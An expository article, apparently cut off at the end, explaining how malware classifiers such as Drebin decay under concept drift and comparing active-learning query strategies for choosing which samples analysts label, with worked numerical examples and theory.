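# Active learning against concept drift in security classifiers, and how to compare strategies fairly

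## Why security classifiers decay and how active learning responds

Antivirus companies and app stores use machine-learning classifiers to separate malicious software (malware) from legitimate software (goodware). Engineers train a classifier on files already labeled as malware or goodware, then run it on new, unlabeled files. Its performance tends to fall over time because legitimate software changes and attackers have a strong incentive to change their malware. This change in the data is called concept drift, and the resulting fall in performance is called time decay.

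Active learning is the most common remedy. At regular intervals, for example every month, a rule called a query strategy picks a small part of the new samples, analysts label them, and engineers retrain the classifier with those labels added. Researchers have proposed many query strategies, usually with results showing that the newest one performs best. Whether these results are comparable depends on details of the experiments, including what the classifier does and how its errors are counted.

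### From an app to a decision

A standard example is Drebin, an Android malware detector that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues introduced in *Drebin* (2014). An Android app package contains compiled code and a manifest, which lists the permissions the app requests and the system events it responds to. Drebin extracts features from both without running the app, such as permissions, calls to particular operating system functions (API calls) and web addresses in the code. It represents the app as a vector $x$ of zeros and ones, with a one for each feature the app has. These vectors are long. In *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022), Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues extracted 465,608 features from a single year of apps.

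Training a linear classifier like Drebin's means finding a weight $w_j$ for each feature and a constant $b$. The score of an app is then

$$f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$$

and the app counts as malware if $f(x) \geq 0$. Angioni and colleagues print some of the weights, so one can follow a decision by hand. A request for permission to mount and unmount file systems adds 0.296. A call to the DES cipher, which malware authors have used to hide parts of their code, adds 0.489, and responding to the system event USER_PRESENT adds 0.803. The address www.google.com subtracts 0.437, because the classifier associates it with goodware. An imaginary app with these four features and no others scores 1.151 (taking $b$ as zero), which makes it malware. Neural networks compute the score differently, often as a number between 0 and 1 with the cut at 0.5, but the last step is the same. Moving the threshold up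 gives fewer false alarms and more missed malware.

Now suppose that a month brings 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malicious, and the classifier does this:

| | Classified as malware | Classified as goodware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Goodware | 9 | 891 | 900 |

Recall is the share of malware that the classifier catches, 80/100 or 0.80. The false negative rate (FNR) is the rest, 0.20. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of goodware that it wrongly flags, 9/900 or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged apps that really are malware, 80/89 or about 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

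$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which comes to about 0.85 here. Plain accuracy is 97.1%, but a program that passed every app as goodware would already reach 90%, so accuracy is not much use.

The 10% malware share matters a good deal. If recall stays at 0.80 and the FPR at 1%, but only 1% of the apps are malware, the same classifier's precision drops to about 0.45 and its F1 to 0.57. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) found estimates of the malicious share of Android apps from 6% to 18.8% and settled on 10% as a rough average. The upper figure came from AndroZoo, a large public collection of timestamped apps. The extended version of the paper (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) put AndroZoo's share at 16.3% as of 2023 and kept the 10%.

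### What drifts

Write $y$ for the label. The joint distribution $P(X, y)$ describes how often each combination of features and label turns up. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define drift as any change in it between one time and the next, $P_t(X, y) \neq P_{t+1}(X, y)$. The joint distribution splits in two ways,

$$P(X, y) = P(X)\,P(y \mid X) = P(y)\,P(X \mid y)$$

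and the usual names for kinds of drift depend on which factor moves.

Covariate shift is a change in the input distribution $P(X)$ while $P(y \mid X)$ stays the same. For example, a new malware family (a group of closely related malicious programs) can bring combinations of features that hardly occurred before. Their correct labels haven't changed, but the training set had no examples of them. Lu and colleagues note that covariate shift is also called virtual drift, because the true boundary between the classes doesn't move. It can still cause errors, because a classifier may have put its own boundary in the wrong place in regions where it had no training examples.

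Prior probability shift is a change in the share of malware, $P(y)$, while each class looks the same as before. If fake shopping apps push malware from 10% to 20% of new apps before Christmas, recall and FPR in the example above hold steady and precision rises from 0.90 to 0.95. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that $P(y \mid X)$ can also change. Here, a borderline app is more likely to be malware than it was in summer. Whether a seasonal surge counts as drift is disputed. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the word for unforeseeable change, so a surge that returns every December would be part of the concept, though a classifier trained only on spring data would still be unprepared for it.

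The remaining kind of shift is a change in $P(y \mid X)$ itself, which is concept drift in the narrow sense. Suppose only malware uses a certain API call one year, and a popular advertising library adopts it the next. Feature vectors that used to mean malware now belong mostly to legitimate apps, and no classifier could have learned this from the old data. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, give the opposite case, a new malware family whose feature vectors look just like those of benign apps. So a new family can be either kind of shift, depending on whether the chosen features set it apart. Barbero and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to say how much error each kind of shift causes, and they follow the custom in security research of calling them all concept drift.

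### How fast classifiers decay

Angioni and colleagues traced the decay of a Drebin classifier feature by feature. For each feature, they multiplied the weight $w_j$ by $m_j$, the slope of the feature's frequency among malware over time. A negative product means the feature is pulling malware scores down. This happens when a sign of goodware spreads among malware, as www.google.com did (weight −0.437, slope +0.049), or when a sign of malware becomes rarer, as DES did (weight +0.489, slope −0.018). If the developer of the imaginary app from before drops the file-system permission and the DES call, and adds an embedded YouTube address (−0.260) and the common VIEW intent, a standard request to display something (−0.462), the score falls from 1.151 to −0.356, and the app passes as goodware even though it can do the same harm.

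Angioni and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. The average score of malware fell towards zero and turned negative after ten months, while the average score of goodware hardly changed. Roughly 100 features accounted for most of the decline. Recall started at 76.4%, fell to 28.8% by the sixteenth month and recovered to 45.3% by the twenty-first, so decay is not always steady. The initial recall was already well below the 94% that Arp and colleagues reported for Drebin in 2014 on a different dataset.

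In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on one year of Android apps, and its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months of deployment. Over seven years, a classifier that was never updated missed 38% of malware on average. Decay can be slower on Windows malware. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) report that the F1 of a classifier using static features (those available without running the program) fell from 0.975 to 0.91 after a year. The speed of decay therefore depends on the classifier and the data, so the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 isn't a general rate. But new threats keep appearing. *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark for studying drift, covers 1,380 malware families in a collection of over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025.

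### Where the labels come from

Retraining needs labels, and in a deployed system these come from analysts who take a suspicious program apart or watch it run in isolation. Researchers mostly rely instead on VirusTotal, a service that checks files submitted by anyone with over 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*. The scanners often disagree, so researchers need a rule for turning the number of positive verdicts into a label. Pendlebury and colleagues count an app as goodware if no scanner flags it and as malware if at least four do. They leave out apps flagged by one to three scanners, which made up about 13% of AndroZoo at the time.

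Other experiments use different thresholds. Chen and colleagues required more than 15 detections for one of their datasets, while Barbero and colleagues used Windows programs with at least 40 and PDF files with at least 5. The "malware" class therefore differs somewhat between experiments. Verdicts also change over time. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that they may take 20 or 30 days to settle after a threat appears.

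Most organisations cannot label everything. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025, as Saul and colleagues note, and a company's analysts can examine perhaps dozens in that time. Ceschin and colleagues call the analyst a bottleneck in the learning process. VirusTotal verdicts also cost money at high volumes.

A classifier can supply its own labels by retraining on its predictions (pseudo-labels), as the Android malware detector DroidEvolver did. Barbero and colleagues found that DroidEvolver stayed fairly stable for most of a two-year test but deteriorated in the last four months. Wrong labels made the model worse, and it then produced more wrong labels. Retraining therefore needs some information from outside the classifier.

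### The monthly loop

Active learning spends a limited number of outside labels where they should help most. The experiments of Chen and colleagues follow the usual pattern. They train a first classifier on the apps of 2012, and then for each following month:

1. The current classifier predicts a label for every new app. These predictions determine the month's FNR, FPR and F1.
2. The query strategy ranks the apps, for instance by how uncertain each prediction is.
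3. Analysts label the apps at the top of the ranking, up to the labelling budget. Chen and colleagues tried budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 apps a month; 50 was about 1% of a month's apps.
4. The newly labelled apps join the training set, and retraining produces the classifier for the next month.

The order matters because no label from a month may influence the predictions that count for that month. Like almost everyone in the field, Chen and colleagues ran a replay on old apps whose VirusTotal labels were already on file. Whenever the strategy selected an app for labeling, the program looked up the stored label instead of asking an analyst.

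With 200 labels a month, the best earlier method cut the average FNR from 38% to 14%, and Chen and colleagues' method cut it to 9%. Most of the gain came from updating the classifier at all, but the choice of samples can still determine whether it recovers from a particular attack. Chen and colleagues compared their method with uncertainty sampling, which picks the apps whose predicted class is least certain. In June 2014, both classifiers missed every sample of a ransomware family called Mecor, and F1 fell to 0.83 for the new method and 0.79 for uncertainty sampling. The new method immediately selected some Mecor samples for analysts to label, and its F1 recovered to 0.94 in July. Uncertainty sampling selected none, and its F1 stayed low for the rest of the year.

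### Neighbouring methods

Several other responses to drift resemble active learning and often appear in the same comparisons. Passive retraining also updates the classifier regularly, but it uses all new samples, or whichever labels happen to arrive, instead of choosing which samples to label. Pendlebury and colleagues treat monthly retraining on every new sample as an ideal upper bound, but an unrealistic one because it requires so much labelling.

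Rejection leaves the classifier unchanged and withholds predictions that look unreliable. The rejected files are quarantined until someone can inspect them. Performance on the remaining files improves, though partly because the hard cases are no longer counted. The workload is also harder to predict than in active learning. A labelling budget is fixed beforehand, whereas rejection usually uses a confidence threshold, and Pendlebury and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance how many files will fall below it. Rejection and active learning can be combined. Barbero and colleagues recommend treating a rising rejection rate as a sign that the classifier is degrading, which can then trigger retraining.

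Drift detection addresses when to update a classifier, but not which samples to label. The Drift Detection Method, one of the best-known algorithms, tracks the classifier's error rate as samples come in. When the rate reaches a warning level, the method starts training a replacement, which takes over if the rate reaches a second, higher level. Measuring the error rate requires true labels, which are scarce in security. Ceschin and colleagues describe alternatives that need no labels and instead compare the data or the classifier's outputs in two time windows. These can miss a change in $P(y \mid X)$ that leaves the inputs looking the same. Even when a method detects drift, someone still has to find labels for retraining.

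Active learning can select samples from a pool or from a stream. The monthly loop is pool-based, so samples accumulate and the strategy ranks them against each other before choosing which to label. Stream-based selection decides on each sample as it arrives, without comparing it to later ones, so it needs a cut-off that keeps the labelling budget from running out early. However, it can send a new attack to an analyst within minutes instead of at the end of the month. How often the model updates is a separate choice. DroidOL and Casandra, two Android detectors, update after every newly labelled app, which Chen and colleagues say takes more computation than training once per labelled batch.

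## How the samples to label are chosen

To see how query strategies differ, suppose a classifier gives five apps malware scores of 0.02, 0.48, 0.55, 0.91 and 0.97, with the threshold at 0.5. The labelling budget is two apps. The app scored 0.02 belongs to a new malware family, but the classifier labels it benign with near certainty.

Random selection gives every app the same chance of being labeled, so it labels the 0.02 app in 40% of draws. It requires no assumptions about the classifier or the features, but it often misses rare malware. If 25 of a month's 5,000 apps belong to a new family, a random sample of 50 has only about a 22% chance of including any of them. The other strategies are meant to improve on this by using information available before labeling, usually the classifier's scores or the distances between apps.

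### Least confidence, margin and entropy

The idea behind uncertainty sampling is that a label close to the decision boundary helps to show where the boundary should run, whereas a label far away from it usually confirms the prediction. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, give the usual three measures for two classes. With $p$ as the malware score, least confidence picks the apps with the largest $1-\max(p, 1-p)$, margin sampling picks those with the smallest $|2p-1|$, and entropy sampling picks those with the largest

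$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

For the five apps, with entropy in bits, the values are:

| Score $p$ | $1-\max(p,1-p)$ | $\lvert 2p-1\rvert$ | $H(p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.141 |
| 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.999 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.993 |
| 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.436 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.194 |

All three rules pick the apps at 0.48 and 0.55 and put the new family last, because each rule sorts the apps only by $d = |p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, the distance of the score from one half. The least-confidence measure equals $\tfrac{1}{2} - d$, and the margin equals $2d$. Entropy is symmetric around one half, and its slope $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$ is positive below one half and negative above it, so entropy falls steadily as $d$ grows. The selections can differ only when scores tie, such as 0.45 and 0.55, and the software has to break the tie.

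A comparison that treats the three rules as separate strategies on a two-class problem therefore tests the same strategy three times. In Minnei and colleagues' experiments, the three gave identical results with a linear classifier at every budget. With a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees), F1 at the smallest budget was 76.3% for margin sampling, 78.5% for least confidence and 78.4% for entropy. These differences probably come from tie-breaking and the randomness of growing the trees, which suggests that a gap of two points in such a comparison may mean very little.

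With three or more classes, the rules can select different samples. For example, a malware family classifier might give one app the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. Margin sampling would select the first app, because its top two probabilities are nearly equal, while least confidence and entropy would select the second.

When engineers move the decision threshold, for example to hold the false positive rate at 1%, the three rules still favour scores near 0.5, even though the apps closest to the new threshold may have different scores.

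Uncertainty sampling can also select many near-duplicates when it picks a whole batch at once. If a developer publishes 200 near-identical copies of an app and all of them score about 0.5, they can use up the month's labeling budget, even though one label would have been enough for all of them. *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the main problem of uncertainty sampling in batches, and several strategies exist mostly to avoid it.

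### Covering the new data: CoreSet

CoreSet ignores uncertainty and spreads the labels over the data. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, look for a set of labelled points such that no point is far from its nearest labelled one. If $s^0$ is the set of samples that already have labels and $s^1$ the set of at most $b$ new ones, the aim is

$$\min_{|s^1| \le b}\ \max_i\ \min_{j \in s^0 \cup s^1} \Delta(x_i, x_j)$$

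where $\Delta$ is a distance. Solving this exactly is expensive, so the usual algorithm is greedy. It finds the unlabelled sample that is farthest from everything labelled or selected so far, adds it to the batch and repeats. In the version of Minnei and colleagues, the search can start either from the existing training set or from an empty set. The choice matters here, since with an empty start the rule spreads its picks over the new month without regard to what the classifier has already learned.

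CoreSet would find the 0.02 app if the app's features differ enough from those of the labelled apps, but this may not be the case. In a vector of zeros and ones, the Euclidean distance between two apps is the square root of the number of features on which they differ. Malware that copies a popular game and adds a payload with four new features is at distance 2 from the original game. A harmless app that differs from another only by having 100 additional, unusual features is at distance 10 from it, so CoreSet would select the harmless app first. CoreSet tends to select large, odd or broken files for the same reason.

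Distance can also be measured between embeddings instead of raw features. Embeddings are the vectors that a neural network computes from its input, typically just before the final layer. Using them helps only if the network has learned a good representation. Ash and colleagues found that CoreSet often did worse than random selection on complex data when the network's design did not suit the data.

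### Combining uncertainty and diversity: CLUE and BADGE

CLUE tries to get labels that are both uncertain and varied. Prabhu, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *Active Domain Adaptation via Clustering Uncertainty-weighted Embeddings*, developed it for image classifiers that have to move from one kind of picture to another, such as from photographs to clip art. It sorts the new samples into as many clusters as there are labels to spend, and asks for a label for the sample nearest the centre of each cluster. Uncertain samples count for more when the algorithm places the centres $\mu_k$:

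$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_{x \in X_k} H(x)\,\phi(x)}{\sum_{x \in X_k} H(x)}$$

Here $X_k$ is a cluster, $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of a sample $x$, and $H(x)$ is the sample's entropy. Dividing the classifier's outputs by a larger constant before converting them to probabilities makes the probabilities more even, which shifts the balance towards diversity. A smaller constant gives uncertainty more influence.

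The weighting assumes that entropy shows which samples come from the new domain. Prabhu and colleagues write the probability that a sample does so as its entropy divided by the maximum possible entropy. This gives 14% for the app at 0.02 and 99.9% for the app at 0.48, although both arrived in the same month. They also point out that uncertainty may be badly wrong after a strong shift, and that nobody can check this without labels from the new data. CLUE can still find a new family that the classifier scores confidently if the family is far enough from everything else to form its own cluster, because the entropy weights move a cluster's centre but do not decide which cluster an app belongs to.

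The name CLUE can refer to two different rules. The original method selects the sample nearest each cluster centre for labelling. Minnei and colleagues print a formula that instead multiplies each sample's entropy by its distance from the centre and selects the largest products, which favours samples at the edge of a cluster. Their verbal description matches the original, so a reader would have to check the code to know which rule produced the results.

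BADGE, the method of Ash and colleagues, asks how much a label would change the model. Neural networks learn by following the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight. Calculating it requires the true label, so BADGE substitutes the predicted label $\hat{y}$. For the last layer of a network with embedding $z(x)$ and class probabilities $p_i$, the part of the gradient that belongs to class $i$ is

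$$(g_x)_i = \left(p_i - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y} = i]\right) z(x)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}=i]$ is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. With two classes, the length of the whole vector works out to

$$\|g_x\| = \sqrt{2}\,\bigl(1-\max(p, 1-p)\bigr)\,\|z(x)\|$$

which is the least-confidence measure multiplied by the length of the embedding and a constant. Ash and colleagues prove that the predicted label always gives the shortest gradient of any label, so the method underestimates how much the true label would change the last layer. For a confident mistake, the underestimate is huge. If the app at 0.02 turned out to be malware, its gradient would be 49 times as long as the one BADGE uses.

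BADGE picks the first sample in a batch at random, then draws each further sample with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest gradient vector already in the batch. This favours long gradients that point in different directions. Suppose the embeddings of the five apps have equal lengths and lie at right angles to each other. Then BADGE includes the 0.02 app about 28% of the time, mostly through the random first pick, which is less often than random selection does. The odds are worse in a real month because thousands of confidently classified apps have gradients close to zero. Once one of them is in the batch, the others are near it and are unlikely to be picked. The batch is therefore likely to include only one app from this group, which contains the new family and all the ordinary goodware.

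### Expected improvement

It would be more direct to ask which label improves the next model most. The rule that Minnei and colleagues call expected average precision retrains the classifier twice for every candidate, once as if the app were goodware and once as if it were malware. It measures average precision (a summary of precision over all thresholds) after each retraining and weights the results by the current class probabilities:

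$$\sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} f_y(x)\; \mathrm{AP}\!\left(f^{(t+1)} \mid (x,y)\right)$$

The rule requires ten training runs for the five apps and would require 10,000 for a month of 5,000 apps. Minnei and colleagues left it out of their Windows experiments because of the computation required.

But a deeper problem for new malware is that the current classifier supplies the weights. Suppose the 0.02 app is malware and learning this would raise average precision by 0.10, while a goodware label would change nothing. The classifier gives the malware label a probability of 2%, so the expected gain is 0.002. An app at 0.48 that would raise average precision by 0.01 under either label is therefore chosen first. Calculating average precision also requires labels, which are missing for the new month. Older labelled apps can stand in for them, but then better detection of the new family hardly changes the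 measured precision.

### Distance from known classes: CADE

Class probabilities add up to one even if a sample fits none of the known classes, so a sample from a new family can get a high probability for one of them. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues) therefore measures how far a sample is from each known class. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a neural network on pairs of samples so that members of the same class are close together in its embedding and members of different classes are far apart. It then calculates the centre of each class and the typical distance of its members from that centre.

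For a new sample at distance $d_i$ from the centre of class $i$, the drift score is

$$A(x) = \min_i \frac{|d_i - \tilde{d}_i|}{\mathrm{MAD}_i}$$

where $\tilde{d}_i$ is the median distance of the class's training samples from their centre, and $\mathrm{MAD}_i$ is the median absolute deviation, which measures how much those distances vary. Yang and colleagues treat a score above 3.5 as a sign of drift. The division allows for classes of different widths. At distance 2.3 from a class with a median distance of 1.3, a sample scores 5 if the MAD is 0.2, but only 2 if the MAD is 0.5. When analysts cannot look at everything above the cut-off, Yang and colleagues rank the flagged samples by plain distance to the nearest centre. Chen and colleagues describe the CADE score they use for querying as the normalised distance, so here too one name may cover different rankings.

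CADE would pick the 0.02 app if the network places the new family far from every known class. Yang and colleagues tested CADE on eight Android malware families, hiding one from training each time, and it detected the hidden family with an average F1 of 0.96. However, the test included no goodware. When Chen and colleagues trained a network in the same way on mostly benign data, about half of the samples from the admogo family landed inside or near the goodware region. Standard contrastive training treats two malware families as no more alike than malware and goodware, so it does nothing to move a new family towards the other malware.

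### Conformal credibility: Transcendent

Transcendent is the rejection method of Barbero and colleagues, which can also rank samples for labelling. It starts with a nonconformity measure, any function that gives higher values to samples that are less like the earlier examples of a class. Let $\alpha^*$ be the nonconformity of the new sample with respect to its predicted class, and $S$ the collection of nonconformity values for earlier examples of that class. The sample's credibility is the share of them that are at least as unusual:

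$$p^* = \frac{|\{\alpha \in S : \alpha \ge \alpha^*\}|}{|S|}$$

A new sample has low credibility when only a small share of known examples fit the class as badly as it does. Barbero and colleagues combine credibility with confidence, which is one minus the highest such share for any other class. Chen and colleagues turned the method into two query strategies. One labels the apps with the lowest credibility, and the other labels those with the lowest product of credibility and confidence. They note that earlier experiments had sorted by credibility and used confidence only to break ties.

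The result depends heavily on the nonconformity measure. For a linear classifier such as Drebin's, Barbero and colleagues illustrate a measure based on distance from the decision boundary, which treats apps close to the boundary as unusual. An app far from the boundary on the goodware side then counts as typical goodware, even if nothing like it appeared in training. Suppose 60 of 200 known goodware apps are at least as close to the boundary as the 0.02 app, and only one is at least as close as the 0.48 app. The two apps' credibilities are then 0.30 and 0.005. Among apps classified as goodware, this measure gives the same ranking as uncertainty sampling, so the 0.48 app always comes before the 0.02 app. A measure based on distance to the centre of the class could reverse the order, under CADE's assumption about where the new family lies.

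### The pseudo loss

Chen and colleagues derive their query strategy from the loss that trains their classifier. An encoder turns an app $x$ into an embedding, and a second network turns the embedding into a malware score $f(x)$. Training minimises the sum of two losses,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{hc} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{ce}$$

where $\lambda$ keeps them at a similar size. The second is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which penalises scores on the wrong side:

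$$\mathcal{L}_{ce}(x, y) = -y\log f(x) - (1-y)\log(1-f(x))$$

A new app has no label $y$. Substituting the predicted label $\hat{y}$ removes the term for the less likely class and leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{ce}(x, \hat{y}) = -\log \max\bigl(f(x),\, 1-f(x)\bigr)$$

This increases with the least-confidence measure, so on its own it ranks samples the same way as uncertainty sampling. It is 0.02 for the app scored 0.02 and 0.65 for the app scored 0.48.

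The other loss, $\mathcal{L}_{hc}$, is the hierarchical contrastive loss. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between the embeddings of apps $i$ and $j$, and $m$ a fixed margin. During training, app $i$ contributes

$$\mathcal{L}_{hc}(i) = \underset{j \in P}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\max(0, d_{ij}-m) + \underset{j \in P_z}{\mathrm{mean}}\, d_{ij} + \underset{j \in N}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\max(0, 2m-d_{ij})$$

The set $P$ contains apps of the same class but not of the same malware family, and these should be within distance $m$. $P_z$ contains apps of the same malware family, and these should be as close as possible. $N$ contains apps of the opposite class, and these should be at least $2m$ away. Unlike CADE's training, this treats different malware families as somewhat alike.

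To score a new app, the method looks up its nearest neighbours among the training apps, whose labels are known, and gives the new app its predicted label. The family is unknown, so the middle term disappears:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{hc}(i) = \underset{j \in \hat{P}}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\max(0, d_{ij}-m) + \underset{j \in \hat{N}}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\max(0, 2m-d_{ij})$$

The set $\hat{P}$ now holds the neighbours whose label matches the prediction, and $\hat{N}$ holds those whose label differs from it. The pseudo loss is $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{hc} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{ce}(x,\hat{y})$, and analysts label the apps with the highest pseudo loss.

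With $m = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, suppose the 0.02 app has two goodware neighbours at distances 1.4 and 1.6 and two malware neighbours at 0.9 and 1.1. The matching neighbours add 0.5 and the contradicting ones add 1.0, for a pseudo loss of 1.52. An app at 0.48 with only goodware around it, all within distance 1, gets 0.65. So the app from the new family ranks first despite its confident score. The method works when an app's position in the embedding indicates a possible error that its score does not. If the encoder had also placed the 0.02 app among goodware, its pseudo loss would be just 0.02 and it would rank last again.

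Some later systems combine several signals or learn the selection itself. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) selects samples with small margins, low confidence and large distances. With two classes, margin and confidence computed from the same probabilities rank samples in the same order, so only the distance adds new information. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to classify an app as goodware, classify it as malware, or reject it and have it labelled. During training, the model gets a large penalty for rejecting an app it would have classified correctly. It therefore learns which apps it tended to get wrong, which helps with new malware only if future mistakes resemble past ones.

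### Unfamiliar, misclassified and informative samples

Much of this work relies on the premise that uncertain samples are the drifted ones. Haque and colleagues, for example, expect many drifted samples near the decision boundary. This makes sense for gradual drift, such as the slow fall in malware scores that Angioni and colleagues traced. An app that changes a little with each version is likely to pass through the uncertain region, where uncertainty sampling has a chance to catch it.

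Samples from a new malware family can fall far from the decision boundary. In a linear classifier, an API call that did not exist during training has no weight. If the malicious part of an app uses only such calls, the app's score comes entirely from its ordinary features and may be as low as a harmless app's. More generally, a linear classifier's confidence grows with distance from the boundary, even where there was no training data.

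A sample is *unfamiliar* if the training data contain little like it, *misclassified* if its predicted label is wrong, and *informative* if adding its label would reduce the next model's errors. These properties often occur together, but none guarantees another.

Chen and colleagues show two drifted samples of a known family, fakeinst, that their encoder placed close to other malware. Despite the drift, the classifier could be expected to classify them correctly, so labeling them would have added little. When FakeInstaller was the hidden family in the CADE experiments, many flagged samples belonged to the known families GingerMaster and Plankton. Yang and colleagues had to count these as false positives because the families were not new, although they note that the changed variants could be worth an analyst's time. CADE can also miss changes that affect the classifier, because it measures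 distance with a separate network. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) objects that this neglects the patterns the classifier depends on. For example, a change in one heavily weighted feature can reverse a prediction without moving the app far in CADE's embedding.

Misclassified samples are not always informative either. If a piece of malware never appears again, it causes one error, and labelling it prevents no others. By contrast, the ransomware family Mecor accounted for 47% of the missed malware in June 2014, and more samples arrived in the following months. Labels for a few of them were very useful, though the hundredth would have been much less useful than the first. Informativeness therefore depends on what else is in the batch and on what arrives later, and no score for a single app can capture that.

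Uncertain samples can be uninformative too. Barbero and colleagues point out that access to the contacts list is suspicious in a torch app and normal in a messaging app. If the features do not record what an app is for, the two can have identical features, and the best possible score for both may be close to 0.5. Uncertainty sampling would keep selecting such apps for labeling every month without making later ones easier to classify.

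McFadden and colleagues remark that rejection rules and query strategies can stand in for one another, and the field often swaps them. But a rejection rule should find misclassified samples, whereas a query strategy should find informative ones. In both cases, the scores are useful only if they are related to the errors. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) found that the errors on one recent Android dataset were concentrated at low CADE distances, which are supposed to indicate that the classifier is safe.

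### What repeated selection does to the training set

Each month's labels become training data, so the choice of samples shapes the next classifier, which in turn shapes the next choice. If a strategy labels an app with features $x$ with probability $q(x)$, the labelled apps follow the distribution

$$P_{\text{labelled}}(x) \propto q(x)\,P(x)$$

instead of $P(x)$. This is sampling bias. Even a perfectly accurate analyst produces it.

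In the earlier example of a month with 1,000 apps, the classifier missed 20 of 100 malicious apps and raised 9 false alarms. If the 20 missed apps are a new family with scores around 0.02, and the 9 false alarms are among the 50 apps closest to 0.5, uncertainty sampling with a budget of 50 finds all the false alarms and none of the missed malware. The labelled batch then has a recall of 100% and an error rate of 18%, compared with 80% and 2.9% for the whole month. Retraining on these labels makes the classifier raise fewer alarms but leaves the new family's scores around 0.02, so the classifier can miss the family again next month, much as happened with Mecor.

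One statistical correction is to weight each labelled app by $1/q(x)$, which makes the weighted average loss an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the whole month. An app with a one-in-ten chance of selection then counts as ten apps. But this requires $q(x) > 0$ for every app, and a strategy that always takes the top of a ranking has $q(x) = 0$ for nearly all of them, so weighting cannot make up for the regions it leaves unlabelled. Reserving part of the budget for random picks solves the problem in principle, but slowly. In the example, ten random labels have about an 18% chance of including at least one of the 20 missed apps.

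Updating a classifier with very few labels can make it worse by chance, even without selection bias. Minnei and colleagues found that some strategies with a 1% budget left the classifier worse than no update at all, and they suggest that small batches can be unrepresentative. Random selection, which has no systematic bias, also fell below the no-update baseline for their linear classifier, with an F1 of 78.5% against 80.0%.

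Attackers can also exploit the selection. Malware with a very low score escapes detection, and under uncertainty sampling it also escapes labelling. Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker could instead submit apps designed to be selected for their high pseudo loss, let analysts label them correctly, and gradually shift the decision boundary through retraining. They know of no established defence.

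### What theory guarantees when the data move

The classic argument for active learning uses the example of searching for a threshold. If 1,024 apps are ordered by a single feature, with all goodware below some unknown point and all malware above it, labelling the middle app rules out half of the possible thresholds, and about ten labels are enough to find the right one. The general version keeps every classifier that agrees with the labels so far and queries samples on which those classifiers disagree.

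The search works only if some classifier under consideration is perfect and the right answer stays the same. If malware later appears at the low end of the order, the old labels have already ruled out every classifier that could flag it, and the search never returns there. Neural networks are a problem even without drift. Ash and colleagues explain that these networks are so flexible that some network disagrees about almost any unlabelled sample, so the method ends up querying everything. Sener and Savarese cite a proof that no greedy strategy works well for all data and all learning algorithms. Other results are more favourable, but they depend on properties of the data or on how quickly the classifiers' disagreement shrinks.

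Sener and Savarese prove a guarantee for CoreSet. If every one of $n$ samples is within distance $\delta$ of a labelled one, then with probability at least $1-\gamma$ the average loss over all the samples differs from the average loss over the labelled ones by no more than

$$\delta\left(\lambda^l + \lambda^\eta L C\right) + \sqrt{\frac{L^2 \log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

Here $L$ is the largest possible loss, $C$ is the number of classes, and $\lambda^l$ and $\lambda^\eta$ limit how quickly the loss and the class probabilities, respectively, can change with distance. According to this bound, a new label helps only if it reduces $\delta$, no matter how many labels there already are.

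Nearly every assumption in Sener and Savarese's proof fits security data poorly. The proof assumes that samples are independent and come from a single distribution, but malware arrives in campaigns and changes from month to month. It also assumes that class probabilities vary smoothly. In security data, one additional API call can separate malware from goodware, which makes $\lambda^\eta$ large and the bound too loose to be useful. The loss on the labelled samples must be zero, which is impossible if two apps with the same features have different labels. The bound also applies to the pool from which the labels came, while the classifier has to work on the next month's apps. Part of the analysis comes from earlier work by Berlind and Urner that allows for a change of domain, but those results hold only for nearest-neighbour classifiers.

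Conformal prediction has a similar limit. Its guarantees require that the order of the samples carries no information (exchangeability) and that every new sample belongs to a known class. Drift violates the first assumption, and in a classifier of malware families, a new family violates the second. Barbero and colleagues therefore treat low credibility as a sign that the assumptions have failed. High credibility does not show that they hold, because a sample from a new family can have high credibility even when both assumptions are false.

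One simple bound does hold under drift. For any fixed classifier $h$,

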